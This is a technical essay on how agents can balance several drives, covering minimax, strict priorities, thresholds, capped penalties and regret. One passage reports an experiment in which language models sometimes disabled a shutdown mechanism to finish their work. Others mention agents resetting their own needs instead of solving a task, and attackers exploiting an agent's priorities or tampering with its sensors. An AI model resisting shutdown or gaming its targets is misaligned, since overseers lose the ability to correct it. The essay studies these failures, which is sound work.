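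Ordinary reinforcement learning can't directly optimise the smallest of several returns. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that can earn one unit of either of two rewards with each action. To keep the smaller total as high as possible, it has to choose whichever reward it has received less of, but a reward function that scores each action without regard to the past can't take those totals into account. Drives make this easier because the agent's current levels are part of its situation, so the designer can reward it for any fall in its largest deviation. But with deviations of 7, 5 and 2, the agent then earns nothing for serving the second or third need, or for heading to the river before it drinks.

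Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how to use weighted sums to maximise the worst objective. Suppose three actions give food and water in the amounts (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If food has weight w and water 1 − w, the best action scores the largest of 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. This best score is lowest, at 1.5, when the weights are equal. Park and colleagues prove that the lowest best score always equals the highest average that any policy can guarantee for the worst objective. A learning algorithm can therefore alternate between improving the policy under the current weights and shifting weight towards the objectives that are doing badly. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, likewise turn worst-case objectives for language models into a series of weighted-sum problems.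 *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the softened rule with hard limits by searching only among policies that violate no safety constraint, including during training.

Finding the right weights doesn't by itself produce the right policy. With equal weights, (3, 0) and (0, 3) tie, and an agent that always takes one of them leaves the other need with nothing. Park and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness, which makes the agent choose each about half the time and average 1.5 for each need. As the bonus shrinks, the agent almost never takes (1, 1), the only action that serves both needs. Splitting its choices this way maximises the worse of the two averages, but carries the same risk as the earlier coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

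Corrado and colleagues apply the same principle to practice time. Each task's share of practice is proportional to e^(ηg), where g is its shortfall from the target and η sets how strongly practice is concentrated on the worst task. For shortfalls of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the shares are about 59%, 26% and 15% at η = 2, and 86%, 12% and 3% at η = 5. Practising only the worst task would make progress on the others unreliable and leave the agent with poor estimates of its performance on them.

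On a set of six simulated bodies that the agent had to move, this was the only method tested that learned both of the hardest, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It gave the ant 40–70% of the practice for the first 50 million steps, while the other methods gave it about 30% for most of training and made no progress on it. The method also raised the worst scores on sets of ten and fifty robot-arm tasks. A rival method practised the hardest unsolved tasks and dropped each one once the agent's performance on it passed a threshold. It did badly on several tasks because performance on a dropped task collapsed and the agent had to learn it again.

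Corrado and colleagues also prove that the worst shortfall approaches the best achievable value, with an error that halves each time training is made four times as long. Here, each task's shortfall is its average over all rounds of training. Two tasks that alternate between shortfalls of 0 and 0.8 have the same averages as two that stay at 0.4, so the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that neglects one task at any given moment.

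## What do strict priorities and thresholds protect?

Under minimax, the choice depends on whichever need is worst, whereas lexical priority ranks the needs in advance. The agent compares options on its top need, turns to the second need only if they tie on the first, and to the third only if they tie on both. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first is the same.

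An animal that ranks food first, then water and rest, prefers levels of (10, 0, 0) to (9.99, 10, 10), so it would give up all its water and rest for a hundredth of a unit of food. Food is completely protected because no gain in another need can make up for losing it, it gets the first share of any budget, and it never waits for another need. Water and rest fail the compensation test, and their results on the budget and long-run tests depend on how much is left after food.

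Large weights can reproduce strict priorities when levels come in whole units. If each need runs from 0 to 10, weights of 121 for food, 11 for water and 1 for rest make one unit of food worth more than the largest possible gain in water and rest combined (110 + 10 = 120 points). This fails when outcomes are uncertain. A 1% risk of losing one unit of food lowers the expected score by only 1.21 points, so an agent that maximizes the weighted sum accepts the risk to gain one unit of water, worth 11 points, while an agent with strict priorities refuses it no matter how much water it would gain.

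### When the top need leaves room for the others

Under strict priority, lower needs affect the choice only when options tie on the top need, so the rule does little harm if ties are common. Suppose an animal ranks food above water, plans one day at a time, and can restore a total of 10 units a day. If food falls by 6 units a day and water by 4, the animal refills food, then water, and both are full every evening. If food falls by 12 units a day, the animal spends all 10 units on food every day and never restores any water.

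An animal that ranks food strictly above water and compares its options minute by minute can neglect water even when food is plentiful. Staying at the food keeps its food level at 10, while setting off for the river lowers it to 9.99, so the animal never leaves. A need can safely be given top priority only if it stays met while the agent does something else, or if the agent checks its level only at intervals.

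Some safety requirements stay satisfied. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* defends a strict ranking by arguing that the ranking's safety objectives are tests an agent can pass at each step without predicting the distant future. The agent automatically passes one test by waiting for a human's approval. Another test checks only whether an action is reversible, compared with doing nothing.

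If the top objective can always be improved further, strict priority leaves no room for the objectives below it. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas imagines an AI that spends all its resources on verifying that it is perfectly safe, and suggests diminishing returns on safety checks as a remedy. That can work when the agent adds its objectives together, but not under strict priority, where even a tiny gain in the top objective outranks everything below it.

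Noise in the agent's estimates also prevents ties. If food would be at 10 under both options but the agent estimates 9.98 for one and 10.01 for the other, it chooses based on that error when it should have compared the options on water.

### Thresholds

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines a rule in which the designer sets a threshold for every need except the last. The agent treats any level above a need's threshold as equal to the threshold, which deliberately creates ties between options. It then compares the options in order of priority. In effect, it raises the first need to its threshold, then works on the second, and so on. The last need has no threshold, so a higher level of it is always better.

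The table applies this to options P, Q and R, which leave food, water and rest at levels of (10, 10, 3), (8, 8, 5) and (6, 6, 6). Food and water share a threshold, and rest has the lowest priority.

| Threshold for food and water | P as the rule counts it | Q as the rule counts it | R as the rule counts it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6, 6, 3 | 6, 6, 5 | 6, 6, 6 | R |
| 8 | 8, 8, 3 | 8, 8, 5 | 6, 6, 6 | Q |
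| 10 | 10, 10, 3 | 8, 8, 5 | 6, 6, 6 | P |

At a threshold of 6, all three options tie on food and water, so the choice depends on rest. At 8, R falls short on food, and the rule picks Q over P because Q does better on rest. At 10, the threshold equals the setpoint and the rule picks P, as strict priority does.

If some option meets the thresholds of the first few needs together, the option the agent picks meets them too. Needs further down have no such guarantee. Until food reaches its threshold, any gain in food still outweighs any loss in the other needs, so with a threshold of 6 the agent picks (6, 0, 0) over (5.9, 10, 10). Tercan and Prabhu point out that one can solve such a problem by checking whether any policy meets the top threshold, then adding the next threshold, and continuing until no policy meets them all. The need whose threshold was added last gets the highest level still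 possible, and later needs only break ties.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme for advanced AI systems. The system discards actions that violate constraints such as privacy or consent, then chooses among the rest by softer preferences such as helpfulness and style. Like the conjunctive rule, this filter can reject every option, whereas thresholded priorities still rank options that fail.

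### One threshold or a threshold on every need

Suppose an animal ranks food above water and water above rest, and can have (10, 10, 0) or (5, 5, 5) units of the three. If only food has a threshold, say 5, both options meet it, so the animal chooses 10 units of water over 5 and gives up all its rest. If all three needs have a threshold of 5, (10, 10, 0) fails on rest and the animal picks (5, 5, 5), as it would under minimax. The animal goes through the needs again and compares their actual levels only if the options tie on every threshold.

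Below the thresholds, the rule behaves much like minimax, because a shortfall in one need outranks any surplus in another. It is less like minimax when several needs are short at once, because the animal ranks them in a fixed order. With the same thresholds, the animal prefers (4, 1, 5) to (3, 3, 3) because food comes first, whereas under minimax it would prefer (3, 3, 3).

Using a series of rising thresholds removes most of this difference. The agent first tries to raise every need to 1, then every need to 2, and so on. An option that keeps every need at 3 or above then beats any option that lets one fall below 3, whatever the order of priority. The worst need therefore ends up less than one step below the level minimax would achieve.

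### Slack

A designer can also create ties by letting the agent do slightly worse than the best it could. Tercan and Prabhu compare a traveller who must arrive within 30 minutes (a threshold) with one who will accept a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest (slack).

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a procedure for slack. The agent finds the best available value of the first objective, discards every action that falls short of it by more than a set margin, and repeats this with the remaining actions for each later objective. It allows no margin for the last objective. With a margin of 2, P and Q both remain after the comparisons on food and water, and the agent picks Q because it is better on rest. If P becomes unavailable, the best food level drops from 10 to 8, so R also remains and the agent picks it instead. Removing an option that the agent wouldn't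 have picked can therefore change its choice between the others, which can't happen with fixed thresholds.

Another problem with using slack for drives is that the margin isn't tied to what the body can survive. If the best attainable food level is 4, a margin of 2 lets the animal settle for a level of 2, even if anything below 3 is fatal. The advantage of slack is that some effort goes to other needs even when food can't reach a satisfactory level.

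Small amounts of slack can also add up. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) allows a little slack at each step of a plan. If an agent may give up 0.1 units of food at each step, relative to the best it could still do, it can lose 10 units in 100 steps. Researchers have proved that slack works as intended when it is small enough, but according to Tercan and Prabhu, that is usually too little to express what a user wants.

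### Why learning agents stall

Thresholds can stop a learning agent from doing anything useful. Vamplew and colleagues encountered this problem in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), where agents had to complete a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. A learning agent has to explore by taking some random actions, and its estimates of risk include the accidents that these actions cause.

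Suppose finishing a task carries a 2% risk of damage, plus one percentage point for every 1% of the agent's actions that are random. The threshold allows a risk of up to 5%. When 10% of the agent's actions are random, finishing carries a 12% risk, which exceeds the threshold. Waiting carries no risk, and safety outranks the task, so the agent waits.

Agents usually explore less as training goes on, so the stall tends to end by itself. In this example, it ends once no more than 3% of actions are random. That can take a while, as in the BreakableBottles world, where some agents' progress on the task levelled off around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. The stall is permanent if the risk comes from the world instead of from exploration, as it would for an agent that faced a 6% risk even when it acted deliberately.

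Smith and colleagues proposed replacing the step at the threshold with a smooth curve such as SFELLA, under which progress on the task always has some value. But a smooth rule can avoid the stall only by sometimes accepting a risk the threshold would have forbidden, such as the 12% here. Waiting is the right behaviour if the limit is mandatory and the task is optional. Waiting is much worse for an animal, because its other needs keep growing in the meantime.

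### Risks that build up over several steps

A threshold can also mislead an agent when risk is spread over several steps. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* uses a task in which a space trader delivers a shipment and returns with the payment. On each leg, the trader can take a slow route that always succeeds, a faster one that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The goal is the fastest round trip with at least an 88% chance of success.

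In *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), a trader must make a round trip with a chance of success above 88%. The best plan is to take the faster route out and the slow one back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, but only 1 of 20 training runs found it. When the trader is about to return, it no longer counts the risk of the outward leg, so the faster route's 90% chance of success clears the threshold and the trader takes it. Because it returns that way, it can keep the whole trip above 88% only by taking the slow route out, which raises the average time to 19.9. An agent whose drives have thresholds could make the same error by accepting each small risk to its water supply without counting the earlier ones.

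Thresholds are also sensitive to errors in the agent's estimates. If the trader overestimates the teleporter's success rate by 3 percentage points, the teleporter changes from unacceptable to the best choice. With a weighted sum, a small error can only make the agent pick an option whose true score is nearly as good, but options on either side of a threshold can have very different outcomes. Some of the 2022 runs settled on plans that didn't meet the threshold.

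Tercan and Prabhu suggest adjusting the agent's policy directly instead of choosing actions from such estimates. Their method looks for changes that improve the most important unmet objective without making more important ones worse, and a setting controls how cautious it is.

### Should some losses have no price?

The case for strict priority is that an agent will sacrifice any need with finite weight if it gains enough elsewhere. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies this argument to shutting down an AI system. If the system adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task, a valuable enough task justifies disobeying. The paper cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown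 mechanism to finish their work.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore drop the Archimedean property, which in this setting is the assumption that enough small gains always outweigh one large loss. Obeying a shutdown instruction then outranks any amount of task value. The system's values also have to depend on the instruction, so that it prefers to shut down when told to and to keep running otherwise. A system that always preferred being off would try to get itself shut down.

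*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to training language models. Its method sends each answer to a specialist model for the most important objective on which the answer falls short. If the specialist's correction would work against a higher-priority objective, the method modifies the correction.

Strict priority is also compatible with most of the usual axioms of rational choice. In expected utility theory, the continuity axiom requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad one is as attractive as the middling one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that an agent that meets the other axioms but not continuity ranks gambles by a list of expected utilities, using each one only to break ties in those before it.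 The paper adds a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of a specified unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The agent must then compare options by their probability of safety and consider anything else only in a tie.

Putting the probability of safety first fixes one fault of the logarithm, which scores a 1% and a 99% chance of an empty store as equally bad. An agent that follows this rule prefers the 1% chance. But it also prefers a 1% chance to a 1.0001% chance, even if the slightly riskier option would fill all its other stores. Two real actions rarely carry exactly the same risk, so differences too small to matter would decide almost every choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority is appropriate only where objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

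A threshold on risk makes ties common again, but the weight given to added risk jumps abruptly at the limit. If the limit is 1%, raising the risk from 0.1% to 0.9% has no effect on the agent's choice, while raising it from 0.9% to 1.1% outweighs any gain in the lower needs.

Pihlakas also warns that an objective with strict priority can cause extreme losses in everything below it, so the top tier must include every objective for which an extreme loss is unacceptable. An animal that ranks food above water, for example, could die of thirst with plenty of food stored. Food, water and rest all belong in the top tier, with curiosity or comfort below.

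The agent then needs another rule to combine the needs within that tier, such as summed squares or minimax. Pihlakas has built workforce-planning software in which some safety objectives strictly outrank performance but trade off against one another. Thresholds still matter here. The more needs the top tier contains, the less often all of them are exactly at their setpoints, so without some tolerance the lower tier would almost never affect a decision.

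## What happens when one drive can never be satisfied?

A threshold lets an agent move on once a need is met well enough, but some needs can never reach it. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas calls such a need a "negative utility monster", because it stays furthest from its target and so takes all the agent's attention. The philosopher Robert Nozick described the original utility monster, a being that gets so much pleasure from every resource that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything.

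Whether an agent fixates on an unreachable need depends on what its effort achieves:

- If no action changes the need at all, every option ties on it. When this need is the worst, plain minimax is indifferent between all the options, while leximin moves on to the second-worst need.
- If effort helps a little but never enough, both rules spend everything on the need for as long as it is the worst, because any improvement in the worst need outranks everything else.
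- If the agent wrongly expects its effort to help, it makes the same choices and gets nothing for them.

An agent's estimates are never exact, so it can easily mistake a need that no action helps for one that some action helps a little. Suppose a river has dried up, but an animal estimates that digging in the riverbed would yield a thousandth of a unit of water. If water is its least satisfied need, leximin makes it dig.

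Summing squares works well when one need can't be met, because that need adds the same penalty to every option. Straight-line distance works less well. An animal that is 6 units short of food gains 1 point by eating a unit if it has enough water, but only 0.48 if it is stuck 10 units short of water. If the effort of eating a unit takes away half a point, the animal stays 6 units short of food even though it could eat.

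### A need that keeps getting worse

Suppose an animal can spend 10 units of effort a day. It loses 3 units of food and 3 of water a day, and one unit of effort restores one unit of either. It also picks up 2 ticks a day, and its target is zero. Removing a tick takes 10 units of effort, so even if the animal groomed all day, it would gain one tick a day. Keeping food and water full takes 6 units of effort a day. If the animal spends the other 4 on grooming, it gains 1.6 ticks a day.

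The table shows what happens if each tick counts as one unit of deviation, all three needs start at their targets, and the animal can switch freely between them.

| Rule | Daily effort on ticks | Daily loss of food, and of water | Daily growth in ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of absolute deviations | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Lexical priority, ticks last | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Summed squares | 4.3 | 0.16 | 1.57 |
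| Minimax and leximin | 6.7 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Lexical priority, ticks first | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Summed squares, with the tick penalty capped at 5 ticks | 0 after the fifth tick | 0 | 2 |

Under minimax, the animal grooms whenever ticks are its worst need. Food and water then fall until hunger and thirst are as bad as the ticks, after which all three get worse together. If the food and water stores hold 10 units each, both are empty after 7.5 days. Compared with keeping them full, the animal gives up 2.7 units of food and water a day to avoid about a quarter of a tick.

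That can still be the right choice. If 10 ticks are as fatal as an empty store, the animal lives for 7.5 days under minimax, but only 6.25 days if it keeps its food and water full. If the animal could survive a hundred ticks, minimax starves it for almost no benefit. The scale alone determines how dangerous the rule treats a tick as being.

Summing squares allows larger deviations in needs that take more effort to meet, so grooming takes effort away from eating only when the ticks outnumber the missing units of food by more than ten to one. From then on, the animal keeps that ratio. After 10 days it has about 16 ticks and is 1.6 units short of both food and water. After 64 days it has 100 ticks and both stores are empty.

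Food and water fall faster with a higher exponent. The ratio of ticks to missing food is about 3.2 to one with cubed deviations and 1.3 to one with tenth powers. Under the exponential penalties of MORE and ELA, the shortfalls in food and water stay only 2.3 units smaller than the number of ticks, so in the long run food and water fall as fast as under minimax.

The plain sum avoids the problem because a unit of effort always removes a whole unit of missing food but only a tenth of a tick. But if the sum weighted a tick more than ten times as heavily as a unit of missing food, the animal would groom all day, as it does when ticks have strict priority, and its food stores would run out in just over three days.

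Queueing theory has a general version of the result for summed squares. *Fluid models of congestion collapse in overloaded switched networks*, by Shah and Wischik, studies servers that receive work faster than they can finish it. Under a policy called max-weight, the server takes each option, multiplies each queue's length by the rate at which that option would serve it, and adds the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. This choice also reduces the sum of squared queue lengths fastest. Shah and Wischik prove that each queue then grows at a steady rate in the long run, and that these rates have the smallest sum of squares the server could achieve. For the animal with ticks, these rates are the 0.16, 0.16 and 1.57 in the table.

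The damage can be greater when the server has to serve needs in fixed combinations. In one of their examples, a server handles four queues, and at each step it can take one job each from A and B, or one each from C and D. Jobs arrive at an average rate of 0.7 per step in A and 0.3 each in C and D. If B also receives 0.7, the server can keep up with all four queues, finishing 2 jobs per step. If B receives more than 1.6, its backlog grows so fast that the server spends all its time on A and B. C and D then get no service, and the server finishes only 1.7 jobs per step because A often has nothing waiting.

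Shah and Wischik show that raising queue lengths to a power close to zero before comparing them almost eliminates the loss. This corresponds to a penalty exponent just above 1, which makes the total penalty nearly a plain sum.

### Why protection leads to fixation

Most of the rules that protect needs make a need pull harder as it gets worse. If the agent can meet the need, the pull fades as the need returns to its target. If it can't, the pull keeps growing. Without a limit, the pull eventually exceeds the strongest pull that food and water can exert before they run out, so the agent lets them run out while it stays fixated on the need it can't meet. Limiting the pull can keep the other needs safe, but large enough gains elsewhere can then make the agent sacrifice a need it could have saved, so a designer has to accept some risk of either fixation or sacrifice.

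This resembles the dilemma in Sakamoto's *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* between sacrificing the worst-off person and giving that person full priority. Sakamoto cites an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a man called Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that we should free him however many people are watching.

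Freeing Jones helps him a great deal, and each viewer loses only a little, but with a need that can never be satisfied, a large sacrifice achieves very little. Jones and the need may each be the worst off, so a rule based only on who is worst off treats the two cases alike. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, explore whether a theory can give the worse-off some priority without making that priority absolute.

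### Limiting the penalty

The simplest remedy is to cap the penalty. In the last row of the table, the penalty for ticks stays the same after the fifth, so the animal stops grooming and keeps its food and water full.

But a cap treats a temporary crisis like a need that can never be met. Suppose the penalty for missing water stops growing once the animal is 5 units short, and a drought leaves it 8 units short. When rain comes, the first 3 units of water don't reduce the penalty, so an animal that looks only one unit ahead never starts drinking. It also has no reason to avoid losing more water, so it would trade its last 2 units for a mouthful of food.

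A milder version squares the deviation up to 5 units, then adds 10 points for each further unit. (Statisticians use the same shape, called the Huber loss, to keep one stray data point from dominating a fitted line.) A unit of effort spent on ticks is then worth at most 1 point. Effort spent on food is worth the same when food is half a unit short, so food and water never fall further than that, and the animal still spends 4 units of effort a day on grooming. Each need still influences the choice, however bad it gets. But beyond 5 units the rule is a weighted sum, and it will let a need fall to its floor whenever the gains elsewhere are worth more than 10 points per unit.

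### Measuring against what is achievable

A designer can also measure each need against the best level the agent could achieve, instead of a fixed target. Decision theorists call the shortfall regret. If no action can improve a need, its regret is zero, so it stops affecting the choice.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies regret in training, where an adversary chooses which environments an agent practises in. An adversary that looks for the worst performance tends to choose impossible environments. Looking for the highest regret instead avoids this, because even the best possible agent would do badly in an impossible environment, so its regret is low.

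Regret can still cause fixation when this particular agent cannot reach the best achievable level. In one example, the agent enters T-shaped mazes but cannot see which end holds the goal. The correct end earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1, so guessing earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret stays at 1 however much the agent practises. In ordinary mazes, the regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-shaped mazes, although the agent could still learn something in the others.

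Beukman and colleagues' solution resembles leximin. Once the agent has done what it can in the environments with the highest regret, the method fixes its behaviour there and repeats the process on the rest. They prove that this preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the highest regret among the remaining environments.

Regret only partly helps the animal with ticks. It would gain a tick a day even if it groomed all the time, so only growth beyond that counts as regret. Applying minimax to regret gives ticks 5 units of effort a day, and food and water each fall by 0.5 a day. The stores last 20 days instead of 7.5, but they still run out, because the best level for ticks is the one the animal could reach by neglecting everything else. A designer could instead set the standard at 1.6 extra ticks a day, the best the animal can do while keeping food and water full. Regret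 would then be zero for all three needs and the stores would stay full, but only because the designer had already decided that food and water come first. The agent also has to know the best achievable level, which it can usually only estimate.

### Revising the targets

When no option meets every target, a designer can shift the targets until one does. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) compares two ways to do this. One shifts all the targets by the smallest total amount, and the other keeps the most important targets fixed and shifts only the rest.

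They tested both on a simulated car that learned by copying an imperfect driver. One constraint limited how hard the car could accelerate or brake. The other required it to brake hard enough to stop before reaching a pedestrian. When a pedestrian appeared close to the car, it couldn't always satisfy both constraints.

| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| The driver it copied | 18% |
| Car with only the acceleration limit | 31% |
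| Car with both constraints, treated equally | 14% |
| Car with both constraints, pedestrians first | 0% |

When both constraints were treated equally, the car broke each to some extent. To put pedestrians first, Andrews and colleagues trained the car in rounds, weakening the penalty for breaking the acceleration limit each round while keeping the pedestrian penalty constant. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this method satisfies the higher-priority constraints exactly and breaks the others as little as possible. The proof requires that the car can meet all the higher-priority constraints together, so it doesn't apply if one of them can never be satisfied.

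In the example with ticks, food and water slowly run out whether the rule picks the smallest total shift (measured as a straight-line distance) or uses summed squares. If food and water come first, both stay full.

Letting the agent revise its own targets is riskier, because it can then satisfy any need by lowering the target. Metoyer's agents did something similar when they reset their needs instead of solving the puzzle. Targets that drift towards current levels also hide neglect, because an animal that has lived on 3 units of food for long enough would have a target of 3 and stop looking for more.

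### Knowing when to stop trying

Another approach limits the effort and leaves the penalties and targets unchanged. If the animal may spend at most 4 units of effort a day on grooming, it always has enough left to keep its food and water full.

*Old Tricks, New Dogs*, a thesis on building animated creatures, warns that too much persistence can make a creature "mindlessly pursue a given goal to the detriment of other goals". It adopts an idea from Ludlow, who studied animal behaviour, that an animal's interest in an activity falls while it is doing it, so it eventually switches to less important activities. Interest can also fall faster when the activity isn't working, and a creature that has learned how long a reward usually takes can adjust how long it keeps trying.

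Max-weight has a limit of this kind for work that passes through several stages. Shah and Wischik describe a data centre where one machine can waste time on requests that a second, overloaded machine will drop. Under max-weight, the first machine measures the urgency of these requests as its own backlog minus the second machine's, so it turns to other work as the second machine falls behind.

Zebrafish larvae stop swimming when it has no effect. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* describes experiments in which researchers held larvae still in a gel, left their tails free, and projected moving stripes below them to make them swim. The stripes either responded to the tail as if the fish were moving forward or didn't respond to it. When swimming has no effect, neurons in the hindbrain release norepinephrine, which acts through another type of brain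 cell to suppress further attempts. A mechanism like this would correct an agent that wrongly expects its effort to help, but it wouldn't stop an animal from grooming too much, because grooming does remove ticks.

An agent can also give up too broadly. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes an experiment in which some people heard an unpleasant noise and had a button that did nothing to stop it. Later, when they could have ended the noise, they didn't try, whereas people without that experience did. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. An agent can guard against it by trying again from time to time to meet the abandoned need. Trying one day in twenty takes 5% of its effort, and the agent will find out within three weeks if trying has started to work.

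### Triage

Pihlakas's answer is triage, which means openly deciding which needs to give up so that the agent can meet the others. According to *Prioritisation to prevent extinction*, emergency doctors with very limited resources may sacrifice a few critical patients who need a great deal of care in order to treat a larger number of less critical ones. Conservationists disagree about what triage means for endangered species. Some take it to mean letting certain species die out, while others take it to mean comparing what each investment would achieve and spending accordingly.

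Comparing investments suits the animal with ticks because it accounts for effort against the ticks achieving little. But it still requires judging how many units of food a tick is worth, and it can go badly wrong if the agent misjudges which needs are hopeless.

In 1974, only four Mauritius kestrels, a species of small falcon, were left in the wild. The environmentalist Norman Myers suggested that conservationists might abandon the species to its "all-but inevitable fate" and spend the money on birds with better prospects. They kept helping it, and by the late 1990s there were 350 to 500 birds, but the number had fallen below 250 by 2021.

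To find out how unusual this was, Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, examined 141 bird and mammal species that had numbered fewer than 50 in the wild at some point since 1950. Conservationists had given 51 of them direct help, such as controlling predators or breeding them in captivity. Of these, 31 recovered to at least 100 animals and 6 died out. Of the other 90, 2 recovered and 33 died out. Conservationists may have chosen species with better chances, so their help may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the recoveries show that many of these species were not hopeless.

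The recoveries also show the danger of a time limit. Half of them took 18 years or more from the start of direct help, and the slowest took 57, so a 15-year limit would have ended help for at least half of the species before they recovered. No one would have noticed the mistake, because an abandoned species usually declines as the pessimists predicted.

### Pushing a need out of range on purpose

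If an agent always attends to its worst need, anyone who can make a need worse can control what the agent does. Suppose someone puts 10 ticks on an animal that had none and was full of food and water. Under minimax, it grooms constantly, and its food and water run out in just over three days. Under summed squares, food and water quickly fall to about 1 unit short and then decline slowly. If the tick penalty rises linearly after the fifth tick, food and water stop falling at half a unit short. A customer of the server with four queues could exploit minimax in the same way by flooding queue B, which would deprive C and D of all service.

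A cap on the penalty prevents this distraction but allows the opposite attack. An attacker can make the agent stop looking after a need just by pushing that need past the cap, or by tampering with a sensor so that the agent believes the need is past the cap. If the need is the safety of the people around a robot, this could be much more dangerous than wasted effort.

A limit on effort restricts both attacks. If the animal can spend at most 4 units of effort a day on grooming, an attacker can waste no more than that, and the animal never stops removing ticks, however many there are. But the limit also applies in a real emergency, when the animal might need to spend all 10 units on grooming.

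## Should too much be penalised as heavily as too little?

Absolute and squared deviations treat 3 units too much exactly like 3 units too little. Few real needs work that way.

Blood glucose is a well-measured example. If it falls too low, a person can lose consciousness and even die. High glucose can also cause an acute crisis, but most of its damage, such as disease of the blood vessels, builds up over years. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, describes a risk score for people with diabetes that reflects this difference. If G is the glucose level in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), then

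f = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381), and the risk is 10 × f².

The risk is zero at a glucose level of 112.5 mg/dL. It is 22.5 at a level of 50 but only 6.8 at 175, though both are 62.5 away from the zero point. Glucose has to reach about 250 before the risk is as high as at 50.

Squaring f treats both sides alike, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the change of scale. Dangerously low readings lie within a few tens of units of each other, while high ones spread over hundreds, so an ordinary measure of variation on the raw scale would mostly reflect the high readings and could miss the lows. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* uses the same score to judge an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning. It averages the risk from low and high readings separately before adding them, so readers can see which kind of error the controller makes.

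Clinicians also weigh lows more heavily. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, asked 330 of them to rank two-week glucose recordings from 225 adults with diabetes, and fitted a score to the rankings. Each percentage point of time adds

- 3.0 points below 54 mg/dL,
- 2.4 points from 54 to 70,
- nothing from 70 to 180,
- 0.8 points from 180 to 250,
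- 1.6 points above 250.

The maximum score is 100. One patient, who was in the target range only 31% of the time but never below it, scored 76. Another, who was in range 55% of the time but below it 15% of the time, scored almost the same, 75. However, the weights reflect clinicians' opinions, and Klonoff and colleagues stress that nobody had yet tested how well the score predicts patients' health.

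### Penalties with two different sides

The table gives five ways to treat the two sides of a setpoint differently. The shortfall is n and the excess is p, and at least one of them is always zero. The signed deviation is d = p − n. The constants k and h set the penalties for a shortfall and an excess, respectively. In the numerical columns, k is 9, h is 1, c is 1 and the band extends 2 units on either side of the setpoint.

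| Penalty | Formula | 1 short | 1 over | 6 short | 6 over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slopes | kn + hp | 9 | 1 | 54 | 6 |
| Two quadratic coefficients | kn² + hp² | 9 | 1 | 324 | 36 |
| LINEX | e^(−cd) + cd − 1 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 396 | 5.0 |
| Deficits only | kn | 9 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Band without penalty | k × (shortfall below the band) + h × (excess above it) | 0 | 0 | 36 | 4 |

The two-slope penalty rises at one constant rate for deficits and another for excesses. When several needs are in deficit, the total penalty is a weighted sum of those deficits, so minimising it can still sacrifice one need, however steep the deficit slope is.

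LINEX is short for "linear-exponential". The penalty is nearly symmetric close to the setpoint, but further out it grows exponentially with a shortfall and by only roughly c points per unit of excess. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, trace LINEX to a 1974 paper by the economist Hal Varian on assessing real estate. With c = 1, it is closely related to the ELA utility, 1 − e^(−d), which always rises with d. Subtracting d from that utility gives it a peak at d = 0, and reversing the sign then produces the LINEX penalty.

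*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) includes the deficit-only drive in its study of agents that keep a running total of each reward they have received. The drive is a weighted sum of each need's shortfall. The paper's planning method has a guarantee for this drive in both fixed-length tasks and endless tasks with discounting. For summed squares, the guarantee covers only fixed-length tasks, because the slope of a squared term has no upper limit.

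Ávila Pires and colleagues compare the same total with a lower and an upper limit, which creates a band. All levels inside the band rank equally, so the agent is free to attend to other needs, much as it is under lexical priority once a need reaches its threshold.

### Aiming above the setpoint

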